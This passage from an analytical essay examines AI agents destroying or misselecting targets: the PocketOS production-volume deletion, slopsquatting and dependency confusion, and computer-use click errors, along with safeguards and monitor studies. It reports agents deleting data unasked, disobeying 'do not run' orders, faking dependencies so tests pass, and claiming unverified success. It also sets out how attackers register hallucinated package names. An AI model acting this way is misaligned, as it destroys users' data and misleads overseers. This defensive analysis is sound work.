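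A successful response comes too late to prevent a mistake, and it would have been the same for a staging volume. It confirms at most that the server carried out the command, and it may not confirm even that. On Railway's support forum, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that volumeDelete had returned "true" while the volume was still there.

Abdelwahab argues that a human knows staging and production are different "even when the API treats them the same", while an agent often doesn't. A person may well hesitate longer before a deletion, but one who had copied the same identifier from the same place would have had no better evidence of which environment it belonged to. The request also had no field for the environment. If Railway had required one, the agent would presumably have entered "staging", and the server could have compared this with its own records and refused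 the request.

### What the agent's explanation is worth

Crane presents the agent's reply as a confession. The agent said it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive command without being asked, and had not read Railway's documentation. These criticisms are sensible, but the model wrote them afterward, when asked. A language model answers a question about its past conduct the way it answers any other, by producing text that fits the conversation so far, which here included a disastrous command and a demand for an explanation.

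Some of the reply can be checked against a log of the agent's commands, which would show whether it looked up the volume or opened the documentation. The log wouldn't show whether the agent guessed that the deletion would stay within staging, because it might have issued the same commands without considering the environment at all. Anthropic's study of Mythos 5 is another reason to treat the reply with caution, because that model's answers about its own conduct changed depending on who it was told would read them. Replaying the PocketOS run from just before the deletion, with the volume's environment visible in some replays, would give better evidence of the cause. Crane's post includes the command and the reply but not the transcript needed for a replay.

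The reply also quotes a rule against destructive "git" commands. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule as worded didn't cover what the agent did. Crane concludes that written instructions can't be the only safeguard. That seems right whether the model ignored the rule or never applied it to this case.

It is hard to say how often agents make this mistake, because deletions can have other causes. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, writes that coding agents "keep wiping production databases", and Crane lists several earlier losses involving Cursor. Crane also describes a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. That agent disobeyed an order, so clearer labels on its targets wouldn't have helped.

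### Credentials that work in only one environment

The simplest protection is to give an agent working in staging a token that works only there. The server's ordinary permission check then distinguishes staging from production, so it rejects an attempt to delete a production volume even if the agent has mistaken the volume for a staging one.

Besides account tokens, Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or a single project, and users could restrict a project token to one environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

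A staging token would have protected PocketOS only if the agent couldn't find a stronger one. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Restricting the token it found to one environment might not have been enough. That token was for managing web domains, and if those were PocketOS's live domains, it would have needed access to production. Crane therefore also wants tokens that allow only certain operations. A token that could change domains but not delete storage would have stopped the agent in any environment.

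Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens that aren't stored on the user's machine. The user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach, but this doesn't separate staging from production if both are environments of the same project.

### Looking up the volume before deleting it

The agent could also have used Railway's API to check what the identifier referred to, since the API can list a project's volumes and give the details of a volume instance. *Railway GraphQL Collection*, a copy of the API's definitions published by jason-tan-swe, lists an instance's environment, the service that uses it, its size and its creation date among those details.

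A lookup would have exposed either of the agent's possible mistakes. It would have returned a record listing the production environment if the volume belonged only to production, or a record for each environment if the volume existed in both. Railway's records are good evidence because they don't depend on the agent's assumptions. They identify the environment by an opaque ID, so the agent would have needed one more request to learn its name. The answer also has to be current, since a target can change between the check and the action.

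A dry run automatically looks up what a command would destroy and shows it without destroying anything. To be useful here, it would have to describe the target in terms a reader can recognise, such as "production database, 40 gigabytes, last changed a minute ago, and all its backups". A message such as "volume 3d2c42fb will be deleted" would only repeat the identifier. Railway's dashboard already let users review pending changes before applying them, but the agent bypassed it by sending its request directly to the API.

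Both methods rely on someone acting on the result. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 often went ahead after seeing signs that its target was real, so showing an agent the word "production" won't prevent a deletion as reliably as blocking the command.

### Typing the name

Crane suggests that anyone who deletes a volume should first have to type its name. The server can then compare the volume the person intends to delete with the one the identifier refers to. If someone believes they are deleting "bookings-test" and types that name, but the identifier belongs to "bookings-live", the server can refuse.

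An agent can unintentionally defeat a confirmation form that requires the volume's name. It may look up the name from the identifier it is using for the deletion, then paste it into the form. This makes the form a shared-source check, which passes for any volume, including the wrong one. For this reason, Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself.

Railway's API gives each volume a single name, so the staging and production instances of a volume share it. The manual for Railway's command-line tool includes an example of deleting a volume by name. A name is easier to read than an identifier, but it doesn't distinguish the two instances. If the agent's mistake was to delete a shared volume, it could have typed the correct name and still destroyed the live data. Typing the environment's name would have been a better test.

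### Asking a person, and waiting

A human approval prompt would probably have saved the PocketOS database, even if it had shown only the raw command. Crane had not asked for a deletion, so a request to approve one would have surprised him. He suggests sending such requests by text message or email, out of the agent's reach.

A confirmation prompt is less likely to catch the mistake when the user has asked for something to be deleted. A developer who has told an agent to clear out the staging database expects a request to delete a volume, and can't tell from an opaque identifier that the volume holds live data. The prompt needs to name the environment, as a good dry run does. People who see these prompts often also get used to approving them without reading.

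Delayed deletion gives people time to notice that the wrong data has gone, although it doesn't check the target. It works well for live data because customers complain quickly when that data disappears. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than enough.

Railway had known that its API lacked this protection. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee explains that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions through the dashboard. A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same delay for the API. Railway now also delays the deletion of backups.

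According to an automated reply from Railway in another thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, administrators get an email with a restoration link when someone deletes a volume. The email also alerts them to mistaken deletions. The volume stays frozen until somebody uses the link, so a mistaken deletion still interrupts the business. A delay protects data that people seldom open, such as old tax records, less well, because the 48 hours may pass before anyone notices the data is missing.

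### Tracing a command back to the request

Software can also check whether each part of a command is based on something the agent was told or found out. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) introduces ProvenanceGuard, a program that does this before the command runs. Provenance is the record of where something came from. The program ignores commands that only read information. For the rest, it sends a language model three questions.

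It begins by asking whether the chosen tool suits the agent's current step. This should catch an agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him. It then examines the command's parameters, which are the values the agent has filled in, such as an amount or a volume identifier. She and colleagues define the requirement roughly as follows:

ParamProven(a) = CanAddress(a) and, for every (p, v) in a, there is some evidence e such that DerivedFrom(p, v, e)

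Here a is the full set of values, which together must be a suitable way to carry out the step. Each value v of a parameter p must follow from some piece of evidence e in the user's request or the results of earlier commands. An amount of $300 fails if the user said $30, but $1,700 passes if the user mentioned owing two months' rent at $850. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.

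Finally, ProvenanceGuard checks whether another command would be equally well supported. If a user says only "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay or decline, so the program blocks the action until the user clarifies. It hides the agent's proposal from the language model that looks for alternatives, so the proposal can't influence the model the way a machine's score can influence a human reviewer who sees it before making up her own mind.

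She and colleagues tested the program on recorded agent runs from two collections. From WorkBench they took 62 runs in which the agent had made a wrong change and 326 in which it had fully or partly completed its task. From Agent-SafetyBench they took runs on tasks with incomplete information. Two of the researchers labelled 148 of these runs as misaligned, meaning the agent had departed from what the user wanted, and 34 as aligned. The team used eleven language models in turn as the checker, five times on each run. They compared ProvenanceGuard with a simple instruction to judge the action and with a single prompt containing all the provenance questions.

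| Average over 11 models | Simple judgement | Provenance in one prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench: misaligned runs missed | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Agent-SafetyBench: aligned runs interrupted | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WorkBench: wrong runs missed | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| WorkBench: successful runs interrupted | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The largest gain is on requests that leave too much unspecified. WorkBench is closer to the PocketOS case because its errors include wrong parameters, and ProvenanceGuard missed nearly one in five of the wrong runs there. A pass from ProvenanceGuard was still much more informative than a pass from the simple judgement. In the WorkBench sample, 84% of all runs succeeded, compared with about 92% of those the simple judgement let through and about 96% of those ProvenanceGuard let through.

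The averages don't show a trade-off that appears with stronger models. With GPT-5 as the checker, the simple judgement missed fewer wrong WorkBench runs than ProvenanceGuard (2.3% against 7.4%) but interrupted more successful ones (45.2% against 13.2%). The comparison on aligned runs is weak because there were only 34. ProvenanceGuard cost an average of about one US cent per run on the four commercial models whose costs the researchers measured.

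ProvenanceGuard might well have allowed the PocketOS deletion, because it judges whether a tool is suitable using the agent's own description of its current step. If the agent had written "delete the staging volume to fix the credentials", a command to delete a volume would have suited that step. She et al. acknowledge that an action can fit the agent's plan even when the plan has departed from the request. Their formal definition requires the step to contribute to what the user asked for, but the program accepts the agent's description of the step without checking that it does.

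The search for alternatives depends on the same description. The program would probably have blocked the deletion if the step had been described as resolving a credential mismatch, because replacing the credentials or asking the user could also do that. Describing the step as deleting a particular volume leaves only one obvious command.

The volume identifier would probably have passed too. It matched a real volume, so the agent almost certainly copied it from a file or an earlier result, and ProvenanceGuard accepts earlier results as evidence. Tracing the identifier to its source doesn't show which environment it belongs to. ProvenanceGuard also checks whether the values suit the step, which could have exposed the error if an earlier result had linked the identifier to production. Otherwise, it would have had to query Railway directly to catch the error.

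## Software packages that AI models invent and attackers register

Looking up the volume would have helped at PocketOS because Railway's records list the environment each volume belongs to. A coding agent can also look up a software package before installing it, but a public registry shows only what somebody has published under a given name, not which package the developer wanted.

### From a name to running code

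To use other people's Python code, a developer types "pip install" and a package's name. The package manager pip looks up the name in the PyPI registry, then downloads and installs the package and any others it needs. JavaScript developers do the same with npm, which is both a package manager and a registry. A package can run its own code during installation, with the developer's access to files and passwords, so the wrong package can do harm before anyone uses it.

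Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. If nobody has registered a name, pip returns an error and installs nothing.

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. According to the security company Aikido, one model apparently merged two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into "react-codeshift". Trying to install a nonexistent package does no harm, but an attacker can ask a model programming questions, collect the names it invents, and publish malicious packages under them. The next person who follows the model's advice then installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025, according to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří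 a doplní malwarem*. The word combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering common misspellings.

### How often models invent names

The main study is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They gave 16 models prompts based on popular programming questions and package descriptions, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They took package names from installation commands in the output, and also asked each model which packages the code or the task required. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were missing from the registries. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

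The models invented 205,474 different package names. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, so most weren't simple misspellings.

The attack is practical only if a model invents the same name repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. An attacker can therefore ask a model similar questions to find many of the names it will give other people. The attacker would usually have to study the model the victims use, because 81% of the invented names came from only one model.

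Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same as for the best commercial models in 2024. The comparison is rough, because Churilov read the names from the models' code without asking for lists of packages, and the newer models may have seen the prompts in training. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. The experiment cost about $1,160, which suggests an attacker could afford a similar search.

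Small models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which adds relevant information to the prompt before the model answers, cut this to 11.5%. Retraining can reduce the rate further. When Spracklen and colleagues retrained one model on valid package names, its rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a coding test halved.

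### Agents that can look a name up

An agent that searches the registry while it works could avoid names that don't exist, but Churilov didn't test such agents. The closest evidence is in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, in which Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked coding agents to set up software projects with documentation doctored to include wrong names. Because the researchers supplied those names, their results show how well agents catch a wrong name, not how often they invent one.

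The agents caught nearly all obvious misspellings, such as "tranformers". Plausible variants, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core", were harder to catch. Claude Opus 4.8 caught these in all 30 runs with each of two coding tools, while Cursor's agent caught them in 2 of 30. None of the four tools in the study automatically checked packages against PyPI before installing them. In 68 of the 91 runs where an agent tried to install a package by the wrong name, it flagged the problem afterwards. By then, a malicious package could already have run its code.

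The same agents were more careful with names from error messages. In one test, an error message contained an instruction to install "data-utils", a real but unrelated package, and every agent refused every time. In the transcripts, they noticed that the project's files didn't list it. Like ProvenanceGuard, they checked where the name came from. This check works only if the files are correct, and in the tests with misspelled names, the researchers had put the wrong name in the files.

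### Why existence does not establish identity

The usual advice is to check that a package exists before installing it. This check catches every invented name that nobody has registered, but misses any that an attacker has registered. Attackers therefore partly control how often the check fails.

Churilov found that people had registered only 25 of 2,282 invented package names within about six months. Some of those people may have been researchers or defenders reserving the names, not attackers. At that rate, checking whether a package exists would still catch about 99% of invented names.

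But that figure leaves out names of existing packages that were wrong for the task. Spracklen and colleagues and Churilov both used the registries to decide which names were invented, so they counted every existing package as real. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives an example that involves no attacker. A model asked for a tool to extract tables from PDF files may recommend "tabula", a package that formats text tables and was last released in 2012. The PDF tool is "tabula-py".

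Part of the confusion comes from Python, where a package can have one name for installation and another in code. For example, a developer installs "tabula-py" but writes "import tabula". This is a name collision, because "tabula" refers to one package in a program and a different one in an installation command.

This also complicates the measurements. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested small models on 300 prompts, about a third of them designed to provoke mistakes. Their detector flagged 179 package names as invented, but 90 of these already existed on PyPI. Of those 90, 54 were names such as "pil" and "faiss", which are correct in an import line. In those cases the model's code may have been right, and the mistake would happen only if somebody used the same name to install the package.

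### What the other checks miss

| Check | What a pass shows | A wrong package that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Somebody has registered the name | Any registered package |
| Publisher | The publisher looks genuine | One with a convincing fake project page |
| Age | The package isn't new | An old package for another purpose |
| Download history | Many people have installed it | One that many people install by mistake |
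| Pinned hash | The file hasn't changed | One that was wrong from the start |
| Approved list | Somebody has accepted it | An approved package for another purpose |

A package's publisher is good evidence that it's the right package if the developer knows who should have published it. On npm, but not on PyPI, an organisation can own a prefix such as "@ember/" that outsiders can't publish under. This protected four of the 104 names that all five models invented.

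A developer who doesn't know a package's publisher has to judge the package by appearances. Raj and Sahu's detector does much the same, relying mainly on the number of maintainers and whether the package links to the code-hosting site GitHub. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, warn that attackers can create fake documentation and GitHub pages that fool even careful developers. A genuine publisher's account doesn't guarantee safety either. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, describes a weakness in a system meant to confirm where new releases come from.

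Refusing to install very new packages gives security firms time to find malicious ones. A one-day wait would have blocked the package that Mythos 5 published, which PyPI removed within an hour. But an attacker can also wait, and the rule delays legitimate new packages.

A package's download count can include downloads by people who got the name wrong. Bagmar and Saraf report that "sklearn" gets about 1.7 million downloads a month, although it is a stub that directs users to install "scikit-learn". Treating its popularity as confirmation of the name would be a shared-source check, because the downloads come from other people's confusion.

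A hash is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Developers can "pin" a package's hash so that the package manager rejects any file with a different one. This protects against later tampering, but a developer who pins the hash of the wrong package will keep installing that package.

An approved list gives stronger protection if people review each package before adding it. Copying the names from the registry does little, since the copy may include an attacker's package. Spracklen and colleagues call even a carefully chosen list a blunt tool that needs constant updating. Such a list can also let through a safe package that does the wrong job, though that would probably break the program rather than expose a password.

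Passing tests don't prove that the right package is present. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) examines what agents do when a project needs a component they can't obtain. Instead of reporting the problem, an automated setup system called SetupX sometimes reported success after the agent had invented a replacement that made the tests pass.

Asking a second model helps less if the two make similar mistakes. When Raj and Sahu's first model kept producing flagged names, they tried a larger model from the same family, which also failed in 71 of 85 cases. The prompts were difficult, so the result doesn't show how much the models' similarity contributed.

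The best way to find a package's correct name is usually to start from the project's official website, because that doesn't depend on the model's suggestion. Even official documentation can be wrong, though. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes company websites whose instructions for AI agents listed unregistered package names. Researchers registered one, and a Fortune 500 company's agent contacted their server within an hour.

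### The right name from the wrong registry

Companies often keep internal packages in a private registry. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described what can happen when a public package has the same name as one of these. Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021) recounts that he noticed a public PayPal project listed packages that existed only inside the company, and wondered which copy a package manager would choose if a public one also existed.

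With one common setting, "--extra-index-url", pip searches both the public and private registries and installs the copy with the higher version number (Willison, 2021). Publishers choose their own version numbers, so an outsider can get pip to install their copy by numbering it 99. Birsan used this kind of substitution, now called dependency confusion, to get into the systems of 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. He earned $130,000 in rewards for reporting the weakness, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021).

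Dependency confusion and slopsquatting both work because the package manager accepts a matching name as proof of identity, and an outsider can publish a package under that name. Dependency confusion needs no language model, and it can happen even when the developer gets the name exactly right, so checking the spelling doesn't help. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* mentions a better remedy, the "--index-url" option, which points pip at a chosen registry instead of adding a second one.

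AI agents can also install a malicious package that shares a real package's name. Bagmar and Saraf wrote instructions telling agents to add a second registry to get an internal package. That registry also offered a malicious copy of pytest, a popular testing tool, labelled version 99. Agents using Anthropic's Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI avoided or flagged the copy every time. OpenAI's Codex did so in only 3 of 30 runs, and Cursor in 2 of 10. In the researchers' tests, a program that checked each package's name, source and version before installation closed most of the security gaps.

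### Attacks and demonstrations

Several of the best-known slopsquatting cases were harmless demonstrations. The researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models kept inventing, and recorded more than 30,000 downloads in three months. According to Root.cz, Alibaba copied the installation command into its own documentation. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido registered "react-codeshift" before an attacker could. AI agents had already spread instructions containing the name to 237 code repositories, according to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks*. An agent that checked the name against those instructions would be relying on an earlier model's mistake. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how researchers used invented names in July to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

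Attackers have also used dependency confusion in practice. Bagmar and Saraf cite "torchtriton", a public package with the same name as an internal component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It stole login keys and other private data from people who ran the standard installation command.

The clearest case of slopsquatting is PhantomRaven, a campaign of malicious npm packages that Koi Security described in October 2025. Root.cz calls it one of the first large public cases in which researchers recognised slopsquatting. The evidence is less clear for "unused-imports", a malicious package with a name similar to the real "eslint-plugin-unused-imports". Xygeni attributes the name to AI models, while DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* says the attacker wanted to catch developers who confused the two packages. Both could be true, and download counts don't show whether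 a person or a model chose the name.

After the experiment, somebody registered one of the invented names, and Churilov found malware under it. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. The npm registry had replaced 13 of these packages with harmless placeholders. A check that only confirms that a package exists would still pass all 13, because the placeholders are registered packages.

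## Computer-use agents that click on the wrong item

An agent that works through a screen often has only a picture and an instruction such as "press Save", whereas a program can look up a software package by name. The agent has to work out where to click, and clicking in the wrong place rarely produces an error message.

### From a screenshot to a click

Many models take a screenshot and return the coordinates to click. In other systems, a program numbers the buttons and fields it finds in the screenshot, and the model answers with one of those numbers. Numbering prevents clicks on empty space, but the model can still choose the wrong number, and it can't choose an item the program missed.

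Large screens leave little room for error because software often shrinks a screenshot before the model sees it. Shrinking a screenshot from 3,840 pixels wide to 1,280 reduces a 16-pixel-wide icon to about five pixels. A model that misses the icon's centre by three pixels on the smaller image misses by nine on the real screen, so the click lands outside the icon and perhaps on the one beside it.

After a wrong click, the next screen often looks right. Suppose an agent has to open the invoice for March 2026 and clicks one row too low, on the invoice for March 2025. The invoice that opens has the same logo and layout. Checking that an invoice has opened wouldn't catch the mistake, because every row in the list opens one, but reading the date would. A click that misses the Save button and lands on blank space can be just as hard to notice, because many programs show nothing after a successful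 save.

### How accurately models click

Researchers measure grounding by pairing screenshots with instructions and drawing a box around the right item in each screenshot. A click is correct if it falls inside the box. This makes scoring easy, but a harmless click on an empty part of the window counts the same as a mistaken click on "Delete".

ScreenSpot-Pro is one of the harder tests. It uses high-resolution screenshots from 23 professional programs with crowded layouts, according to *DRS-GUI* (2026). When the test appeared in early 2025, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, got 18.9% of the items right. General-purpose models did worse. *AutoFocus* (2026) lists GPT-4o at 0.8%. The highest score collected in *MHVF* (2026) is 87.9%, from GUI-Lens, which uses GPT-5.5 and zooms in on the screenshot in stages.

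Much of the progress comes from zooming in. OS-Atlas-7B itself reaches between 31.0% and 49.7% in the same collection, depending on how the surrounding software searches the screen. Icons remain harder than text. A model trained as described in *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) found 72.0% of text items but only 32.9% of icons. A model can read a label and match it to the instruction, but it has to know what an icon means. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes a method that inspects parts of the screen more closely. It raised accuracy on icons in computer-aided design programs from 14.1% to 40.6%, still less than half.

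Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *BiGrounder* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores 64.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro before any extra training, while *AutoGUIWorld* reports 31.7% for the same model. The difference presumably comes from the set-up, such as the prompt or screenshot size, and is larger than most of the improvements the papers report.

Ordinary screens are easier. The 9-billion-parameter model in *Seg2Click* (2026) scores 55.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro but 94.1% on ScreenSpot-v2, which covers everyday websites, phones and desktop programs. Even so, if each click independently had a 94% chance of being right, an agent would get ten in a row right only about 54% of the time. After a wrong click, whether it finishes the task depends on whether it notices the mistake.

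### When the item isn't on the screen

Every item in an ordinary grounding test has a correct target on the screen, so declining to click never improves a model's score. OSWorld-G, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues published in 2025, is an exception. In 54 of its 564 items, the instruction refers to something that isn't on the screen, and the correct response is to refuse.

Models seldom refused. In the 2025 results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 21 of the 54 (38.9%). OpenAI's Operator, an agent built to use a web browser, refused none. The researchers' own model, Jedi-7B, refused only four, although its training had included instructions that didn't match the screenshot. Several of these models were good at finding items that were present, but that skill doesn't seem to bring the ability to tell when an item is missing.

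An overall score can hide a model's failure to refuse when the target is absent. On OSWorld-G, a model that always clicks could still get 510 of the 564 test items right, or 90.4%. The method in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* scores 77.8% on this benchmark, which it could have reached whether it refused all of the items with absent targets or none of them.

Absent items probably matter more in real use than their share of the test suggests, because a wrong click tends to cause them. If an agent fails to open the "Export" window, it may next try to press "Confirm" in a window that isn't there. Abstaining at this point would reveal the earlier mistake, while clicking whatever most resembles a "Confirm" button adds a second mistake and may confirm something else.

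### Acting on the wrong record

An agent can also click where it meant to and still change the wrong record, because it has confused two similar ones. Agents that work through code instead of a screen can make the same mistake. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks in which the agents wrote code to control copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar.

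One task involves two copies of a text file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The agent has to delete the copy misfiled in the top folder, then read the other and tag it if it mentions Argentina. A search for the subject returns both copies, so only their location shows which one to delete. Box would report a successful deletion whichever copy the agent deleted.

The test catches the error by comparing the service's entire database before and after the run. It lists every record that was added, deleted or changed, and checks the list against the changes the task calls for. An agent that makes any other change scores zero, however much else it got right, so one that deletes the wrong copy fails even if it reports success. This is a strong check, but somebody has to write down the expected changes in advance. In everyday use, software could at least show the user the list of changes,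 which would make a missing file easier to notice.

Pysklo and colleagues define a "reference resolution error" as misunderstanding what a word such as "it" refers to, or confusing similar entities. They don't give a separate rate for this error, but group it with 15 other kinds of faulty reasoning, and at least one of the 16 occurred in 53.6% of the runs they analysed. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the nine models tested, labelled the errors.

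The study also shows that an invented identifier can be safer than a real one that belongs to the wrong record. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash opened a private conversation in Slack and received its identifier, but then used a different one it had made up. Slack returned an error because no such channel existed. If the model had copied the identifier of another real conversation, the message would probably have gone to the wrong person, as the PocketOS agent's identifier led to a real volume.

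Users' habits make an agent more likely to choose the wrong record. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated customers who would make agents fail without making the task impossible. These customers might reveal their requests one at a time or leave out details until the agent asked. In a test of telephone support, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 81.5% with the usual simulated customer to 56.2% with the one found by the search. Human reviewers examined 150 failed runs that had passed the automated checks. They found that the customer had kept to the task in 148 and the agent had made an identifiable error in 143.

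The researchers compared 139 pairs of runs to find out what went wrong. In each pair, GPT-5.4 had succeeded with the usual customer and failed the same task with a harder one. In one recurring failure, the agent acted before listing all the options. It took the first option that would work, or acted on a record while it was still unclear which one the customer meant, and so sometimes changed the wrong record. This was especially common when customers revealed their requests gradually. For instance, a customer with two Netflix charges might naturally mention "the Netflix charge". An agent that stops at the first one it finds misses the second, and so has no reason to ask which one the customer means.

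These 139 pairs don't measure how often agents choose the wrong record, because Xie and colleagues picked them for the agent's failure and their category also includes choices that were merely worse than another available option. The right record was usually available to the agent, though, since the same agent had completed the same task with a more forthcoming customer.

### How often agents correct themselves

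In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. They identified 1,403 errors and checked whether the agent later fixed each one without help. In one run, an agent looking for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" into it. The agent noticed the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

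| Agent's model | Tasks | Errors the agent fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Websites | 32.8% |

The median recovery took two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the websites, though one took 78. Fixing only some errors seems to have helped little. Agents that fixed all their errors completed 60.0% of tasks, those that fixed only some completed 18.0%, and those that fixed none completed 20.6%.

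The recovery rates cover every kind of error, and mistaken targets may well be harder to fix than most. An agent that types an airport code into the address bar soon sees a page unrelated to flights, whereas one that edits the wrong customer's record still sees a customer's record, as it expected. Errors like the second are also easier for labellers to miss. Two language models marked the errors first, and three researchers then checked every label, but the researchers could see the models' answers, so their review was only partly independent. If errors with no visible sign went unlabelled, the true recovery rate is lower.

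After recovering from one error, agents fixed 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned the first time. The gap could also arise because some types of error are easier to fix, and a type that an agent has already fixed is more likely to be one of them.

Deciding when to step in is difficult even for an observer who knows that something has gone wrong. The researchers told a language model which step contained an error and asked whether the agent would recover. The model failed to flag 43% to 56% of the errors that the agents never fixed. A method trained on earlier recoveries failed to flag 25% to 41%.

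### When a model judges the work

Many agents finish by checking their own work, but their reports aren't always reliable. In one of the *Agent-Diff* tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a shared page in Box and add eight files to it. Without the documentation, it used the wrong part of Box's interface and got back empty values. It then reported that it had created the page, added the files and verified the result, although nothing it had read from Box supported this. With the documentation, it created the page, then retrieved a list of the contents from Box, which confirmed that all eight files were there.

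A separate model that judges the agent's work can also miss its mistakes. In 2025, Moises Andrade and colleagues gave multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, records of agents using websites, desktop programs and robots, and compared each model's verdict with the known outcome. The models tended to approve what they were shown, and often wrote out reasoning that justified a mistake. The researchers called this "agreement bias", and it persisted when they let the models do more computation before answering. The same models nevertheless had a good idea of what a correct outcome should look like.

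The proposed remedy is to have the judge first read only the task and describe what success would require, so that the agent's work can't influence the description. The judge then reads the record of the run and assesses it against that description. Andrade and colleagues report that this raised accuracy and the detection of failures by up to 20 percentage points. For much the same reason, ProvenanceGuard hides the agent's proposed command from the model that looks for alternatives.

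A hypothetical example shows how much such a gain helps. Suppose half of an agent's runs are right, and a judge approves 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. An approved run then has a 61% chance of being right. If the judge approves only 40% of the wrong runs, the chance rises to 70%, which is a real improvement but still too low to rely on for deleting files.

The remedy catches more wrong targets when the judge's description is specific. An invoice from the wrong year would satisfy "an invoice should be open" but not "the invoice should be dated March 2026." The same model also writes and applies the description, so if it overlooks a detail when writing, it won't check that detail later.

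### Whether confidence predicts a miss

An agent could avoid some wrong clicks if it had a reliable estimate of when its grounding model was likely to miss. The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Another is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to the digits of its answer. The 2025 paper on HyperClick, a grounding model, tested both methods on general models and on models trained for screens. Neither matched actual accuracy well, and the models tended to be overconfident.

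A model's confidence in the digits of a click position is a poor guide to whether it has chosen the right item, partly because the digits specify a point on the screen rather than an item. The model may seem unsure because it gives similar probabilities to positions 498 and 502, even though both are on the same button. It may also give the exact position of the wrong button with high confidence.

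Asking for the same click several times avoids part of this problem. If the answers scatter across the screen, the model probably hasn't located the item, though closely grouped answers show only that it is consistent. SafeGround, a method published in 2026, measures this scatter and accepts only clicks below a cut-off. It sets the cut-off using test items with known answers, so that the expected share of wrong clicks among those accepted stays below a chosen limit. Clicks above the cut-off can go to a stronger model. On ScreenSpot-Pro, combining the models this way was up to 5.4 percentage points more accurate than using the stronger one, a version of Gemini, alone.

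The limit holds only if the screens in use resemble those used to set the cut-off. Scatter is a sign of uncertainty, so it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If a model always takes the "Archive" icon to mean "Save", all ten answers will land on the same wrong icon. Repeating the question is then a shared-source check.

An agent can also use its uncertainty to decide which parts of the screen to search more closely. *AutoFocus* does this, and it improved all the models it was tried on. *Seg2Click* has the model mark the pixels it would accept as a click before it picks one. If two items fit the instruction, this map could in principle show two separate patches, which would be a reason for the agent to stop.

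### When the screen changes before the click

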